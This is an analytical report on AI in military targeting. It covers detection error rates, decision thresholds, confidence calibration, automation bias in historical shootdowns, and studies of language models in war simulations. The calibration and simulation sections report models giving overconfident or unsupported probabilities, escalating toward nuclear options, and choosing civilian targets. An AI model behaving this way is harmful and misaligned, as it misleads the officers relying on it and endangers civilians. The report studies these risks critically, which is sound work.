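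Before any check, the odds that an object is a threat are 1 to 99. A threat is 18 times as likely as a harmless object to trigger a flag (90% against 5%), so each flag multiplies the odds by 18. The odds are 18 to 99 after one flag and 324 to 99 after two. A third flag would make them 5,832 to 99, a probability of about 98%.

The multiplication is valid only if the checks are independent, meaning that an error by one does not change the chance that the other will err on the same object. If the second check is another program that examines the same image, and the fault lies in the image, it repeats all 495 false alarms and precision stays at 15%. Even if only a tenth of the false alarms have a cause that makes both checks err, precision after two checks falls from 77% to about 53%.

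Shared causes of error are easy to overlook because the checks can look very different. Two programs may have been trained on the same pictures, or two analysts may have read the same report. In Belgrade, checking a second targeting database would not have revealed that the embassy had moved. A useful second check would fail for a different reason from the first. For example, a radar image can help when cloud blocks the view, and a patrol can help when a camouflage net does.

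### The threshold rule

How sure should staff be before they act? Let *p* be the probability that the object is a threat. C_false is the cost of acting against a harmless object, and C_miss is the cost of failing to act against a real threat. Acting has an average cost of (1 − *p*) × C_false, because the object is harmless with probability 1 − *p*. Holding back has an average cost of *p* × C_miss. Acting is the better choice only when *p* × C_miss is greater than (1 − *p*) × C_false, which rearranges to:

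*p* > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

The threshold depends only on how bad a false engagement is relative to a miss. If a commander judges a false engagement to be 20 times as bad as a miss, the threshold is 20/21, or about 95%.

Each action has different consequences, so each needs its own threshold. The ratios below are invented for illustration, except for the 20 to 1 ratio given above.

| Action | Cost if harmless : cost of not acting on a threat | Bar |
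|---|---|---|
| Look again | 1 : 50 | 2% |
| Nominate | 1 : 1 | 50% |
| Fire | 20 : 1 | 95% |

Under these thresholds, a single flag, at 15%, justifies only another look. Two independent flags, at 77%, justify a nomination, and it would take a third to reach the threshold for firing. If a system shows the same red box in all three situations, the officer cannot tell which of these responses is justified.

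The threshold for nominating a target is the easiest to set too low. A mistaken nomination does little harm if reviewers catch it. But if they approve nearly everything, it is almost as harmful as a mistaken strike, and the threshold should rise towards 95%.

The rule compares acting now with not acting at all, but staff can often wait for another picture. If time allows, that may be worthwhile even for an object above the threshold. The rule also covers only one decision at a time. *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare* (Manson, 2026) reports 5,000 targets struck a day. If a force did strike that many, each with exactly a 95% chance of being a threat, about 250 strikes a day would hit something harmless. The law of armed conflict also forbids some attacks whatever the ratio.

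Every threshold implies a judgement about how bad a false engagement is compared with missing a real threat, whether or not anyone chose it. Some people will object to weighing a wrongful death this way, but leaving the judgement unstated doesn't avoid it. A threshold of 50%, a common software default, treats the two errors as equally bad. A crew that fires on a probability of 71% treats a false engagement as only about 2.4 times as bad as a miss (0.71 divided by 0.29).

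The people accountable for the strike should therefore decide the ratio. Whitworth described positive identification as the "prerogative" of the president, the defence secretary and the officers to whom they delegate authority to engage. Those officers, with legal advice, should set the ratio in writing before an operation, and engineers should convert it into a setting that operators can see but can't change unnoticed. Pierson found limited doctrine for handling confidence scores and uncertainty, so at present the ratio may well be a developer's default.

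### Published accuracy in the field

The rule needs a true probability, and public evidence on military image recognition provides very few. The best-known figures for Maven come from a 2024 Bloomberg report, which Livingstone (2026) repeats in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*. According to that report, Maven was correct about 60% of the time, but less than 30% of the time in bad conditions, while human analysts were correct 84% of the time.

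These figures are old, and other accounts disagree on what they measured. York (2024), in *NYT*, describes them as rates for identifying a tank and says they fell to 30% in snow. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) reports the lowest rate in desert terrain. Because the accounts give such different settings, the safest reading is that bad conditions could halve Maven's accuracy. A reader also can't use the 60% in the base-rate calculation, because it doesn't separate misses from false alarms.

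More than half of Maven's detections were wrong in its early use by special operators, after it first went to Somalia in 2017, according to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026). The technology has improved a great deal since then. In his 2025 speech, Whitworth reported that the delay in running NGA's models had fallen by 80% in a year and that the agency had accredited two models, but neither fact shows how often the models are wrong.

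*Beyond Benchmarks* (Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues, 2026), from the Dutch research organisation TNO, provides a newer measurement, though not of Maven. It tested a general-purpose image classifier on 289 pictures of military vehicles from three public videos of the war in Ukraine. The classifier was right 81% of the time on one video, 88% on another and 45% on the third, a difference the paper links to video quality. The unweighted average of about 71% would have misled anyone working with the third video. The researchers had already cut out each vehicle, so the classifier didn't have to find it, and it sorted vehicles only into broad types such as trucks and self-propelled artillery. They weren't trying to build the best possible classifier, so the differences between videos matter more than the accuracy levels.

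### Why accuracy falls

A classifier learns which visual patterns went with which label in its training pictures. Some of those patterns belong to the object, and others are shortcuts, such as a desert background behind most of the tanks. When the pictures change, the shortcuts stop working. Engineers call such a change distribution shift, and *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) separates several forms of it. In a covariate shift, the inputs look different, as when snow covers the vehicles. In a label shift, each kind of object looks the same but becomes more or less common, which is a change in the base rate. In a concept shift, the same picture takes on a new meaning, as when a militia starts to carry rockets in ordinary farm trucks.

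A change of sensor can make a classifier much less accurate. In *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* (2021), Major General Daniel Simpson described an experimental program that had learned from one sensor's angled view of a single missile. When the Air Force gave it pictures of several missiles taken by another sensor from almost directly overhead, it was right perhaps 25% of the time. Radar recognition has the same weakness. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) describes radar image data as highly sensitive to the sensor, the resolution and the viewing angle.

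Terrain can change which program is best. *SULAND v2* (2026), a benchmark for detecting surface landmines, found that the ranking of detectors changed when they were tested in unfamiliar conditions, and that larger models did not reliably keep more of their accuracy. The detector that does best in a test on familiar ground may therefore be the wrong one to buy.

Camouflage is harder still because opponents design it to defeat recognition. Ihor Matviyuk, who directs a Ukrainian drone company, told Livingstone that automatic targeting captures fewer than half of targets because they are all camouflaged. He thought it worked better against targets in the open, which might include Iran's fixed military sites.

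Training can recover part of the loss. Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026), in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, used an image generator to add camouflage to ordinary photographs of military vehicles, trained a detector on the results and tested it on real camouflaged vehicles. The detector's score, which runs from 0 to 100 and reflects both missed objects and incorrect detections, rose by 20.1 points for foliage and 14.4 for netting. It rose by only 4.4 points for less familiar multi-spectral camouflage, and only after the team had adapted the generator with real examples. Most of the pictures were close-ups taken from the ground, in which the vehicle was still plainly visible. The difficulty was telling similar vehicle models apart, so the detector could often find a vehicle but misidentify it.

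An object that was missing from training, such as the irrigation rig, can get a high score for the wrong label. Many classifiers divide a total score of 1 among a fixed list of labels. A score of 0.71 for "launcher" from such a classifier means only that the picture resembles a launcher more than anything else on the list.

### Whether a stated confidence is a probability

A program's confidence doesn't necessarily fall with its accuracy. The Air Force program that was right about 25% of the time reported 90% confidence in its answers. Software that nominated everything above a 50% confidence threshold would have passed them all.

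Language models show a milder version of the same fault. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on six sets of questions. The models' average confidence was 88%, but they were right 79% of the time. They were underconfident on easy questions and overconfident on hard ones. In the hardest version of one task, a model had to guess a person's age at death to within a year from little more than their sex and a minimum age. Average confidence was 34.2%, while the true chance of success was 9.6%. This pattern is awkward for a command centre because an officer most wants a confidence figure in hard cases, such as a half-hidden vehicle.

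Average confidence was closer to average success in models built to reason step by step than in ordinary chat models. Across all versions of the lifespan task, the reasoning models averaged 53.5% confidence and 54.2% success, while the chat models averaged 66.5% confidence and 52.8% success.

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and used the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome. An answer given at 90% adds 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong, so lower is better. Someone who guessed among four options and honestly stated 25% each time would score 0.1875. The two best models scored 0.103, about the same as the study's one human tester, but five models did worse than honest guessing. One of those was among Google's newest models at the time, so a recent release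 date is no guarantee. The Brier score also rewards correct answers, which means that 0.103 is not purely a sign of good calibration.

Neither study used satellite images or military reports, and newer models have since replaced the ones they tested, so neither replaces a test on the actual task. There is some reason to think the percentages models give for their confidence could become more reliable. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models carry fairly reliable internal information about whether an answer is right, but that the percentage they write is almost unrelated to it. Adjusting the models' internal activity brought the written percentage closer to that information, but customers of a closed model usually don't have the access needed to do this.

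A customer can still correct the number from outside the model. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) describes temperature scaling, which makes a model's confidence more or less extreme until it matches the results on held-out data. A simpler method is to collect many cases in which the model answered "90%" and display the share that were right instead. If only 60% were right, the officer sees 60%. Either correction is valid only while conditions resemble those of the test. A change in the base rate can suddenly invalidate it, so staff should recheck it after a move to new terrain or a sharp change in enemy activity.

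### When the model rewords another program's score

Suppose the detection program in the Palantir workflow that CSIS describes labels the vehicle a launcher with a score of 0.71, and tests in similar terrain show that such labels are right 30% of the time. The assistant then writes that it is "85% confident" the vehicle is a launcher. It has no evidence beyond the score, so the 85% is unsupported. The software should show the tested 30% and prevent the model from adding its own figure. It should also treat the label, the assistant's sentence and any answer the assistant gives when asked if it is sure as one source.

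A model that examines the photograph itself does provide a second check, but it relies on the same photograph as the first. The two checks can easily share more than that. In the TNO study, Alblas and colleagues wanted to speed up the search for patterns in a classifier's mistakes, and for the military pictures they used the same model to classify and group the images. Both steps could therefore miss any differences the model can't detect. They concluded that the method might speed up human checking but did not yet justify automating it.

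The assistant adds useful information when it finds separate evidence, such as the patrol's report of an irrigation rig. A probability of 30% means odds of 3 to 7. If an analyst judges that such a report is ten times as likely when the vehicle is harmless than when it is a threat, the odds become 3 to 70, or about 4%. The factor of ten should come from past cases or a named person, and an ordinary program should do the calculation. A probability of 4% is far too low for nomination but still above the 2% threshold for sending someone to look.

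## How a classification can lead to fire before a person reviews it

Software that connects sensors to weapons can start preparing a strike on the vehicle beside the barn as soon as the vision program outputs "rocket launcher", before anyone has found the patrol's report. By the time an officer sees a request to approve the strike, a drone may be circling the barn and a rocket crew may be waiting for the order, even though nobody has checked the label.

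### From label to request

The table follows the vehicle through an invented system that prepares every step by itself.

| Step | What has become the default | What has dropped out of view | What it costs to say no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | The record reads "rocket launcher" | The score of 0.22 for farm machinery | A few seconds of an analyst's time |
| Alert | The vehicle tops the threat list | The patrol's report of an irrigation rig | A written reason for dismissing a threat |
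| Sensors | A drone leaves a road to watch the barn | Whatever is now on the road | An hour of drone time already spent |
| Weapon and message | Software reserves a rocket crew and drafts the order | The label's score and the age of the images | Undoing a plan that other staff rely on |
| Approval | A finished order needs one click | The families in the barn, if the search missed them | Blame if the launcher is real and hits the convoy |

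Refusing becomes harder at every step, even though the evidence may not improve. If such labels are right 30% of the time, this one still has a 30% chance of being right when the officer reads the request, unless the drone has filmed something new. A drone that films the same net from above mostly confirms that something is under it. An officer who sees an alert, a drone feed and a reserved weapon could easily mistake them for three separate signs of a threat.

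People are also more likely to notice a wrong refusal than a wrong approval. If the officer wrongly refuses, rockets may hit the convoy at noon and everyone will know why. After a wrong approval, images will show a burnt vehicle, much as they would if the vehicle had really been a launcher.

Real systems already help with most of these steps. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, a 2026 commentary from a London defence institute, lists targeting tasks that tools in Maven assist or perform, including identifying and tracking objects, directing sensors, matching weapons to targets and estimating harm to civilians. A person must still approve a fire order before Maven sends it. But Manson described to GZERO Media an Army artillery targeter who began as a sceptic and later was clicking "accept, accept, accept" as possible targets came up, with little idea why the machine had flagged them.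 This is one man's experience, and it doesn't show whether he accepted any targets he should have rejected.

### Automatic fire, veto and approval

A weapon can fire automatically within limits that people set beforehand, such as an area, a type of object and a period of time. Alternatively, it can fire unless a person vetoes the shot, or wait until a person approves it. Even when a person must approve, the software may already have chosen the target, the weapon and when to request approval.

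The official names can mislead. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), an Army engineering psychologist with more than 35 years of work on air defence, explains that the Patriot missile system in "automatic" mode fires unless the operator halts it, which this report calls a veto mode. In "semi-automatic" mode, it needs approval to fire.

To compare the three, suppose that radar at an air base detects a fast object, and that an interceptor missile must launch within 90 seconds of detection to stop it. After 12 seconds, software labels the object a cruise missile. By 20 seconds, the software has turned other sensors towards the object, chosen an interceptor and drafted the order. The operator needs 10 seconds to notice and read an alert and 5 more to press a button. An interceptor takes 25 seconds to arrive. The object is actually a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder (the device that identifies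 it by radio). At 70 seconds it turns towards the runway, which makes this obvious.

| | Automatic | Veto | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| At 20 seconds | The interceptor launches | A 30-second countdown starts | A request appears |
| Time left for thought before launch | None | 15 seconds | Up to 55 seconds |
| If the operator does nothing | It has already fired | It fires at 50 seconds | It never fires |
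| When the interceptor hits | 45 seconds | 75 seconds | 60 seconds, if the operator approves at once |

In veto mode, the aircraft turns five seconds before impact, which is too late for an operator who needs 15 seconds to react. In approval mode, the aircraft survives only if the operator has not yet approved fire at 70 seconds. An operator who approves quickly destroys it at 60 seconds.

An operator who waits for the turn gives up the chance of a second shot. If the object were a real missile, the first interceptor would have to leave by 65 seconds for the operator to see it miss and fire another. A telephone call to air traffic control could also take 40 of the 55 seconds. Approval mode gives the operator time, but training and fear of a miss may discourage operators from using it.

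### Patriot batteries in 2003

The invented aircraft resembles a British Tornado that an American Patriot battery shot down on the night of 22 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, as it returned to its base in Kuwait. Both crew were killed. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry. The battery's computer classified objects by flight profile and other signs, including the lack of a transponder reply. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars, were very broad and covered types from all over the world, and the Tornado met them as it descended towards the airfield.

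Several things that could have corrected the label were missing. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely a power failure that set off no warning in the cockpit. The computer treated the lack of a reply as evidence of a missile. The battery had not loaded the codes for a simpler identification signal that all coalition aircraft used. The battery's crew also had a poor picture of the airspace because their main communications equipment was still on its way from the United States.

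The crew had about a minute to decide. They had been trained to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. The inquiry concluded that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

Commanders responded by putting the launchers on standby, so that the system could stay in automatic mode without firing. Less than two weeks later, electromagnetic interference created a false track of a ballistic missile. According to Hawley, an officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare, but because the batteries were still in automatic mode, his order had the same effect as an order to fire. The first launcher to become ready fired. There was no ballistic missile to hit, and the interceptor's seeker found a US Navy F-18 instead, killing the pilot.

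Such errors were likely because coalition flights far outnumbered enemy missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, counted about 41,000 coalition flights and nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles. If the system had mistaken one flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would have produced about four false targets alongside the nine real ones. The two friendly aircraft made up 18% of Patriot's engagements in the war, a rate that the US Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable.

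Patriot's classifier followed fixed rules and produced no prose, so these cases don't provide an error rate for language models, but they do show how a crew can treat a label as an instruction. Hawley concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is, in effect, fully automatic. A language-model assistant might have helped by warning that the identification codes were missing, or it might have made matters worse by turning the computer's criteria into a persuasive paragraph about a missile.

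### USS Vincennes and Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988, while fighting small Iranian boats in the Persian Gulf, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The year before, an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, USS Stark, and killed 37 sailors. The Vincennes's computer system had tracked the airliner's flight correctly, but the crew misjudged it.

The US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) traces the misidentification to a single code. Ships query aircraft by radio, and some of the reply codes belong only to military aircraft. A crewman selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas, an airfield that fighters also used. For almost 90 seconds, he left his equipment set to receive replies from the airfield's distance while the airliner flew on. The equipment received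 a military code, possibly from an aircraft on the ground, and he announced that the airliner was an F-14 fighter. The airliner sent a civilian code throughout its flight.

Another crewman then tagged the track "F-14" on a large shared screen. The ship's crew began addressing their radio warnings to an Iranian fighter. When Vincennes reported an approaching F-14, the regional task force commander agreed to the engagement, provided the ship warned the aircraft first. He had no working data link to check the identification. One officer called out that it might be a commercial aircraft, and the captain raised his hand in acknowledgement. The captain of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, had judged that the aircraft was not a threat.

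In the last half-minute or so before the order to fire, a crewman reported that the aircraft was descending, as if to attack, but the ship's Aegis combat system showed it climbing past 11,000 feet. The large screen could not show live altitude, so checking it meant reading a small display on a console. The captain's air-defence adviser had one directly in front of him but did not look at it, and told investigators that he had "no reason to doubt" the crew. The captain decided to fire about three minutes and 40 seconds after he first learned of a possible threat. General George Crist, the head of Central Command, estimated that the captain really had less than a minute to decide.

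Senior officers disagreed about how much the errors mattered. Crist thought the false report of a descent may have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought neither error decided the outcome. He argued that without the F-14 label, the track would still have been labelled "unidentified assumed hostile", and the captain would have had to treat it the same way. Crowe was defending the captain, but if he was right, the default label was dangerous by itself.

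The case is poor evidence that machines mislabel targets. The senior investigator, Rear Admiral William Fogarty, concluded that the captain might not have fired if he had relied on the combat system's data alone. A language-model assistant that used the track data could have shown the captain that the aircraft was climbing. One that summarised the crew's voice reports would probably have shown it as descending. The summary might also have included the fact that several people agreed, because three others supported the crewman's report, though perhaps not independently.

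### The allegations about Lavender

Air-defence crews have minutes at most to decide whether to fire. The reports about Israel's Lavender system concern planned attacks on people in Gaza, which officers could have taken longer to review. *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Israeli magazine +972 and its sister publication Local Call, reported that the system had marked tens of thousands of Gazans as suspects for assassination. The Guardian put the number at 37,000, according to UPI (2024).

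In the central passage of Abraham's article, reproduced by Longreads (2024), an unnamed source says that officers normally spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure that the person was male. They did this despite knowing that the system made "errors" in about 10% of cases and sometimes marked people with only a loose connection to militant groups.

Ten percent of 37,000 is 3,700 people. The true number of errors could be higher or lower, depending on how the army defined a militant and checked its sample. The reported check, which confirmed that the target was a man, could hardly reduce that number, because a man with only a loose connection to a militant group would pass it however long the officer spent on it. To catch such an error, the officer would have to examine the man's connection to the group.

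The Israeli military denies the account. In a statement quoted by The Washington Times (2024), it said that it does not use an AI system that "identifies terrorist operatives" or predicts whether someone is one, and that analysts have orders to examine each target independently. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) records that the military also called Lavender "simply a database" and not a list of operatives it may attack. Days later, a spokesman defended its use for collecting and analysing information about alleged Hamas targets. The two sides therefore agree that Lavender exists but disagree about what officers did with its output. Both accounts could be partly true if the orders required a full examination and some officers skipped it.

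Later work criticises the tools, but no public measurement confirms or refutes the 10% or 20-second figures. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four Israeli digital tools relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. In the interview *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak discussed an analysis which concluded that Lavender violates international humanitarian law. Ben Daniel argues in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (2026) that AI made mass bombardment look like thousands of legally defensible decisions.

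According to Ben Daniel's article, as described in Anadolu Agency's *İsrail ordusu, yapay zeka sistemleri ile Gazze Şeridi'ndeki kitlesel yıkımını sistematik hale* (2026), the chief of staff told the cabinet two days into the war that his forces had hit 1,500 targets, and Prime Minister Netanyahu reportedly asked why it was not 5,000. If that is accurate, the demand for more targets came before the software supplied them, and a better classifier alone would not have removed it. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* notes that outsiders cannot fully verify the reports without access to the military's systems.

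Lavender, as these accounts describe it, is not a language model, but the allegations are relevant because they describe a formal approval step that had become too brief and too narrow to catch a wrong label.

### What agents add

On Vincennes, people passed the error along. Agents could do the same faster, with no person following their messages. Suppose one agent reads the image of the farm and writes "possible launcher, 0.71". Another updates the track, which has a field for type but none for uncertainty, and enters "launcher". A third queries the database for launchers that could hit the bridge, and the results include the vehicle as a recorded fact. A fourth reserves a rocket crew, and a fifth writes, "A launcher threatens the noon convoy." Each agent has handled its input sensibly, but the final sentence is much stronger than the evidence supports.

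The first agent may also treat the system's own earlier guess as evidence. If it consults the track before it examines the next image, it finds "launcher" there and may give the vehicle a higher score. Designers can prevent this by storing the original score with the track and hiding earlier conclusions from any agent meant to check them.

Even if each of the five agents is right 95% of the time, all five will be right only about 77% of the time, assuming their errors are independent.

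Constant scanning also creates more chances for a false alarm. An officer might ask about the farm twice a day, while an agent could check it every minute, or 1,440 times a day. If each check had a 0.1% chance of a false alarm and the checks were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a day would be about 76%. Real checks of the same barn are far from independent, so the true figure would be lower, but changes in light and viewing angle still create new chances for a mistake. If the system saves the one alarm and discards the 1,439 checks that found nothing, the officer will see only the alarm. Something similar happened on Vincennes, where, according to Crist, the military code came in only once but the F-14 label stayed.

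More alerts also leave less time for each. If agents sent 5,000 options a day to ten reviewers who each worked eight hours, each option would get about 58 seconds. The Pentagon has published no error rates for its Agent Network, so outsiders don't know how often its agents pass on mistakes. Defense One warns that agents can't detect their own errors unless their makers implement them carefully. Pashkov told the outlet that he worries less about a dumb agent than about a confident one with no log and no person responsible for its decisions.

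### When waiting costs lives

Some attacks leave no time for review. If five missiles approached the air base together, the operator would have 70 seconds but would need 75 just to read the alerts and press the buttons. Hawley criticises Patriot but accepts that defence against large missile salvos needs a high level of automation. He also warns that operators who trust a system too little can stop it from working when they need it.

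Patriot's record in 2003 supports him. Its batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. The Defense Science Board judged eight of the engagements successful and the ninth probably so, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths among coalition forces. Nobody knows how many people the missiles would otherwise have killed, so that number can't be compared exactly with the three aircrew who died. After the F-18 was lost, the Air Force allowed Patriot to fire only with its specific permission. This restriction was also risky, because getting permission often takes longer than a ballistic missile's flight allows. Hawley notes that, luckily, no more missiles came.

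Slow human targeting also kills civilians. Besides the Belgrade embassy, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco cite the 2015 American airstrike on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, which killed 42 people. General John Campbell, then the commander of US forces there, said that the aircraft's targeting system had at one point correctly lined up with the intended building, but that the crew stuck with a physical description they had matched to the hospital. Like the crew of the Vincennes, they trusted the wrong source. A fair judgement of AI targeting would compare its error rate with that of the human process it replaces, under the same conditions, but no such comparison is public.

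The case for speed is strongest when an object is already flying towards people and commanders can set narrow limits on what the weapon may hit. It is much weaker for a parked vehicle. At the farm, the officer has two hours before the convoy reaches the bridge and can tell the convoy to wait.

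## Asking the assistant to recommend an action

An officer with two hours to spare can hold the convoy, but a list of recommended actions may not include that option. Suppose the officer asks the assistant, "What are our options against the launcher beside the barn?" The wording implies that the vehicle is a launcher and that the officer wants to attack it, so three ways to strike the barn would be a good answer.

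### From a request to a ranked list

Planners call each possible plan a course of action. To draft one, the assistant needs the commander's aim, such as getting the convoy over the bridge by 12:30, along with the limits on the use of force and a list of available units. Software can fetch the units' positions from a database and add extracts from doctrine, the armed forces' written guidance on how to fight. The model writes several plans from this material, a program or another model scores them, and the officer sees them ranked by score.

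The US Air Force splits the work among several tools. Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* describes a trial in May 2026 in which one tool recommended possible actions against a target, another ranked weapons or other capabilities for each action, and a third added the support they needed. If the first tool leaves out the option to keep watching the target, neither of the others has the task of adding it.

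Scoring depends on choices the officer may never see. Here are three invented options for the farm, marked out of ten on three criteria. The last two columns combine the same marks with different weights.

| Option | Protects convoy | Spares civilians | Keeps timetable | Weights 50/20/30 | Weights 40/40/20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strike with rockets | 9 | 1 | 10 | 7.7 | 6.0 |
| Send a patrol to look | 6 | 9 | 6 | 6.6 | 7.2 |
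| Hold the convoy | 9 | 10 | 1 | 6.8 | 7.8 |

The strike ranks first under one set of weights and last under the other. Under the first set, it wins despite scoring 1 out of 10 for sparing civilians, because its score for punctuality makes up the difference. Any option that breaches a firm limit on force should therefore be removed before scoring starts. The strike's score of 9 for protecting the convoy also assumes that the vehicle is a launcher, although the patrol's report of an irrigation rig had cut the probability of that to about 4%. If a language model assigns the scores itself, they need the same testing as its confidence figures.

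### How the question steers the answer

The commands available to a planning assistant can rule out waiting, as they did in COA-GPT, an experimental assistant from the US Army's research laboratory. In *COA-GPT*, Goecks and Waytowich (2024) reproduce the instructions they gave the model. It had to order every friendly unit either to move somewhere and attack any enemy on the way, or to attack a particular enemy. It could not order a unit to wait or just watch. This suited the test mission, which was to destroy all hostile forces and seize an objective, but the same two commands would be a poor starting point for the farm.

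A few extra sentences can also change what a model chooses. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a study by CSIS and the data company Scale AI, tested eight models on the same crises with and without added text that described a threat to the state's survival and raised a nuclear strike as a possible response. With the added text, three of the eight models chose nuclear threats or nuclear use more often.

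Models can also favour options in certain positions on a list, so Jensen and colleagues shuffled the options on every run. An assistant in a command centre should do the same before it recommends one. Otherwise, its recommendation may partly reflect the order in which a programmer listed the options.

### Machines against planning staffs

Goecks and Waytowich tested COA-GPT in a modified version of the strategy game StarCraft II. The model, a version of GPT-4, commanded 16 units against 17. The game gave 10 points for each unit that crossed a bridge and each enemy unit destroyed, and took away 10 for each retreat over a bridge and each friendly unit lost. For each version of the system, the researchers ran five plans ten times each. The best version, after human feedback, scored on average 3.4% less than one human expert.

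COA-GPT wrote a plan in seconds, but it lost more of its own units than the expert did. One likely reason is that it gave orders only at the start, while the expert could change them throughout. The game's scoring system, rather than officers, rated the plans, and it did not account for civilians. The Army still calls COA-GPT experimental. It took the system to a large exercise at Fort Irwin in July 2026, but the U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026) gives no performance figures.

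The Air Force has compared machines with staffs more directly, in a series of two-week experiments called DASH. In the second, in the summer of 2025, seven teams of developers built tools to match weapons to targets. The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reports that the software was about as accurate as people. It says 70% of one tool's recommendations were valid, and a single adjustment would have raised that above 90%. Two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. An officer who spent a minute on each would need five hours to review one company's solutions to one problem.

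Major General Robert Claude, a Space Force officer with no connection to the AI model, gave a less enthusiastic account in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. He said the software produced ten options in about eight seconds and the staff produced three in 16 minutes, but not all of the software's options were workable. He gave the example of a weapon with an infrared sensor chosen for a cloudy day. According to the official release, the machines produced 30 times more options than people did, so the two accounts probably count different things.

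In the third experiment, in September 2025, the tools drafted whole courses of action in under a minute, while people took about 19 minutes (Henley, 2026, *Human-machine teaming in battle management*). Of the best tool's plans, 97% were "viable and tactically valid", compared with 48% of people's plans.

The Air Force both ran the experiment and evaluated the plans, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). Neither account names the evaluators or mentions whether they knew which plans came from a machine. Colonel John Ohlund, who leads the programme, told Breaking Defense that the organisers had deliberately put staff under stress and given them problems outside their normal training. One participant had two years' training and no experience with electronic warfare. The company that reached 97% had reworked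 every spreadsheet and narrative in the briefing pack so that its software could process them.

The 97% is also the result for the best of several tools, while the 48% describes people in general. It isn't clear from the two accounts which tools used language models, so the 97% can't be attributed to any particular assistant. Organisers added weather by hand, for example by closing an airfield, so the weather problem from the summer got little further testing. Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that drafting courses of action is one of 13 steps towards a plan that a force can carry out.

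Newer trials are more realistic but have produced few numbers. In the combined trial of May 2026, airmen and Space Force members evaluated the tools while the developers sat behind them. This helps the developers fix the software, but it isn't an independent test. One captain said that his team finished five or six tasks in the time that one used to take. The analysis was still under way when Ohlund spoke to DefenseScoop (*Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, 2026). In a later DASH experiment, the rules of engagement changed partway through a scenario (Henley, *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*), but the Air Force gave no figures for speed or workable plans. There is strong evidence that machines draft plans faster, but the evidence that the plans are better comes mainly from one tool in one experiment.

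### What models choose in simulated crises

A workable plan can still be a reckless one. Since 2024 researchers have put models into invented crises to see how far they go.

The two best-known early studies are now mainly of historical interest. Rivera and colleagues (2024) had each of five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.0, play eight countries over 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions ranging from negotiation to nuclear attack. Elbaum and Panter (2025) report in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* that all five models escalated, sometimes suddenly. The worst was GPT-4-Base, the only one that developers had not trained on human feedback. Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared models with national security experts in a simulated US–China crisis. Payne (2026) writes in *AI Arms and Influence* that they found the models significantly more aggressive than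 the experts, while Jensen and colleagues write only that models can be.

Elbaum and Panter then tried to make the models escalate less. They ran a version of Rivera's game with Mistral-7B, a small open model, ten times for each setting. Every action had a score, from −2 for steps such as peace talks to 60 for nuclear escalation.

| Setting | Average escalation score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Original instructions, temperature 1 | 6.37 | |
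| Temperature close to 0 | 3.33 | −48% |
| Model first writes about balancing aims and risks | 4.61 | −28% |
| Model first writes about de-escalation | 2.76 | −57% |

Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its next token. The added instructions were under 50 words. Even under the settings that worked best, scores still rose over the 14 days, although they ended about 40% lower than with the original instructions. The researchers didn't measure whether the countries achieved their aims, so some of the calmer plans may have been worse at achieving them.

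*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) examined how strikes chosen by language models would harm civilians in a simulated air conflict among six countries. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 each ran 30 simulations. Llama chose at least one purely civilian target, such as a hospital or a refugee camp, in about 67% of its simulations, GPT-4o in about a third and Gemini in about 17%. Drinkall also gave each civilian or dual-use target an expected number of civilian deaths based on past attacks, such as 5 for a bridge and 210 for a hospital. The average expected deaths per strike rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five, as the models chose more harmful targets.

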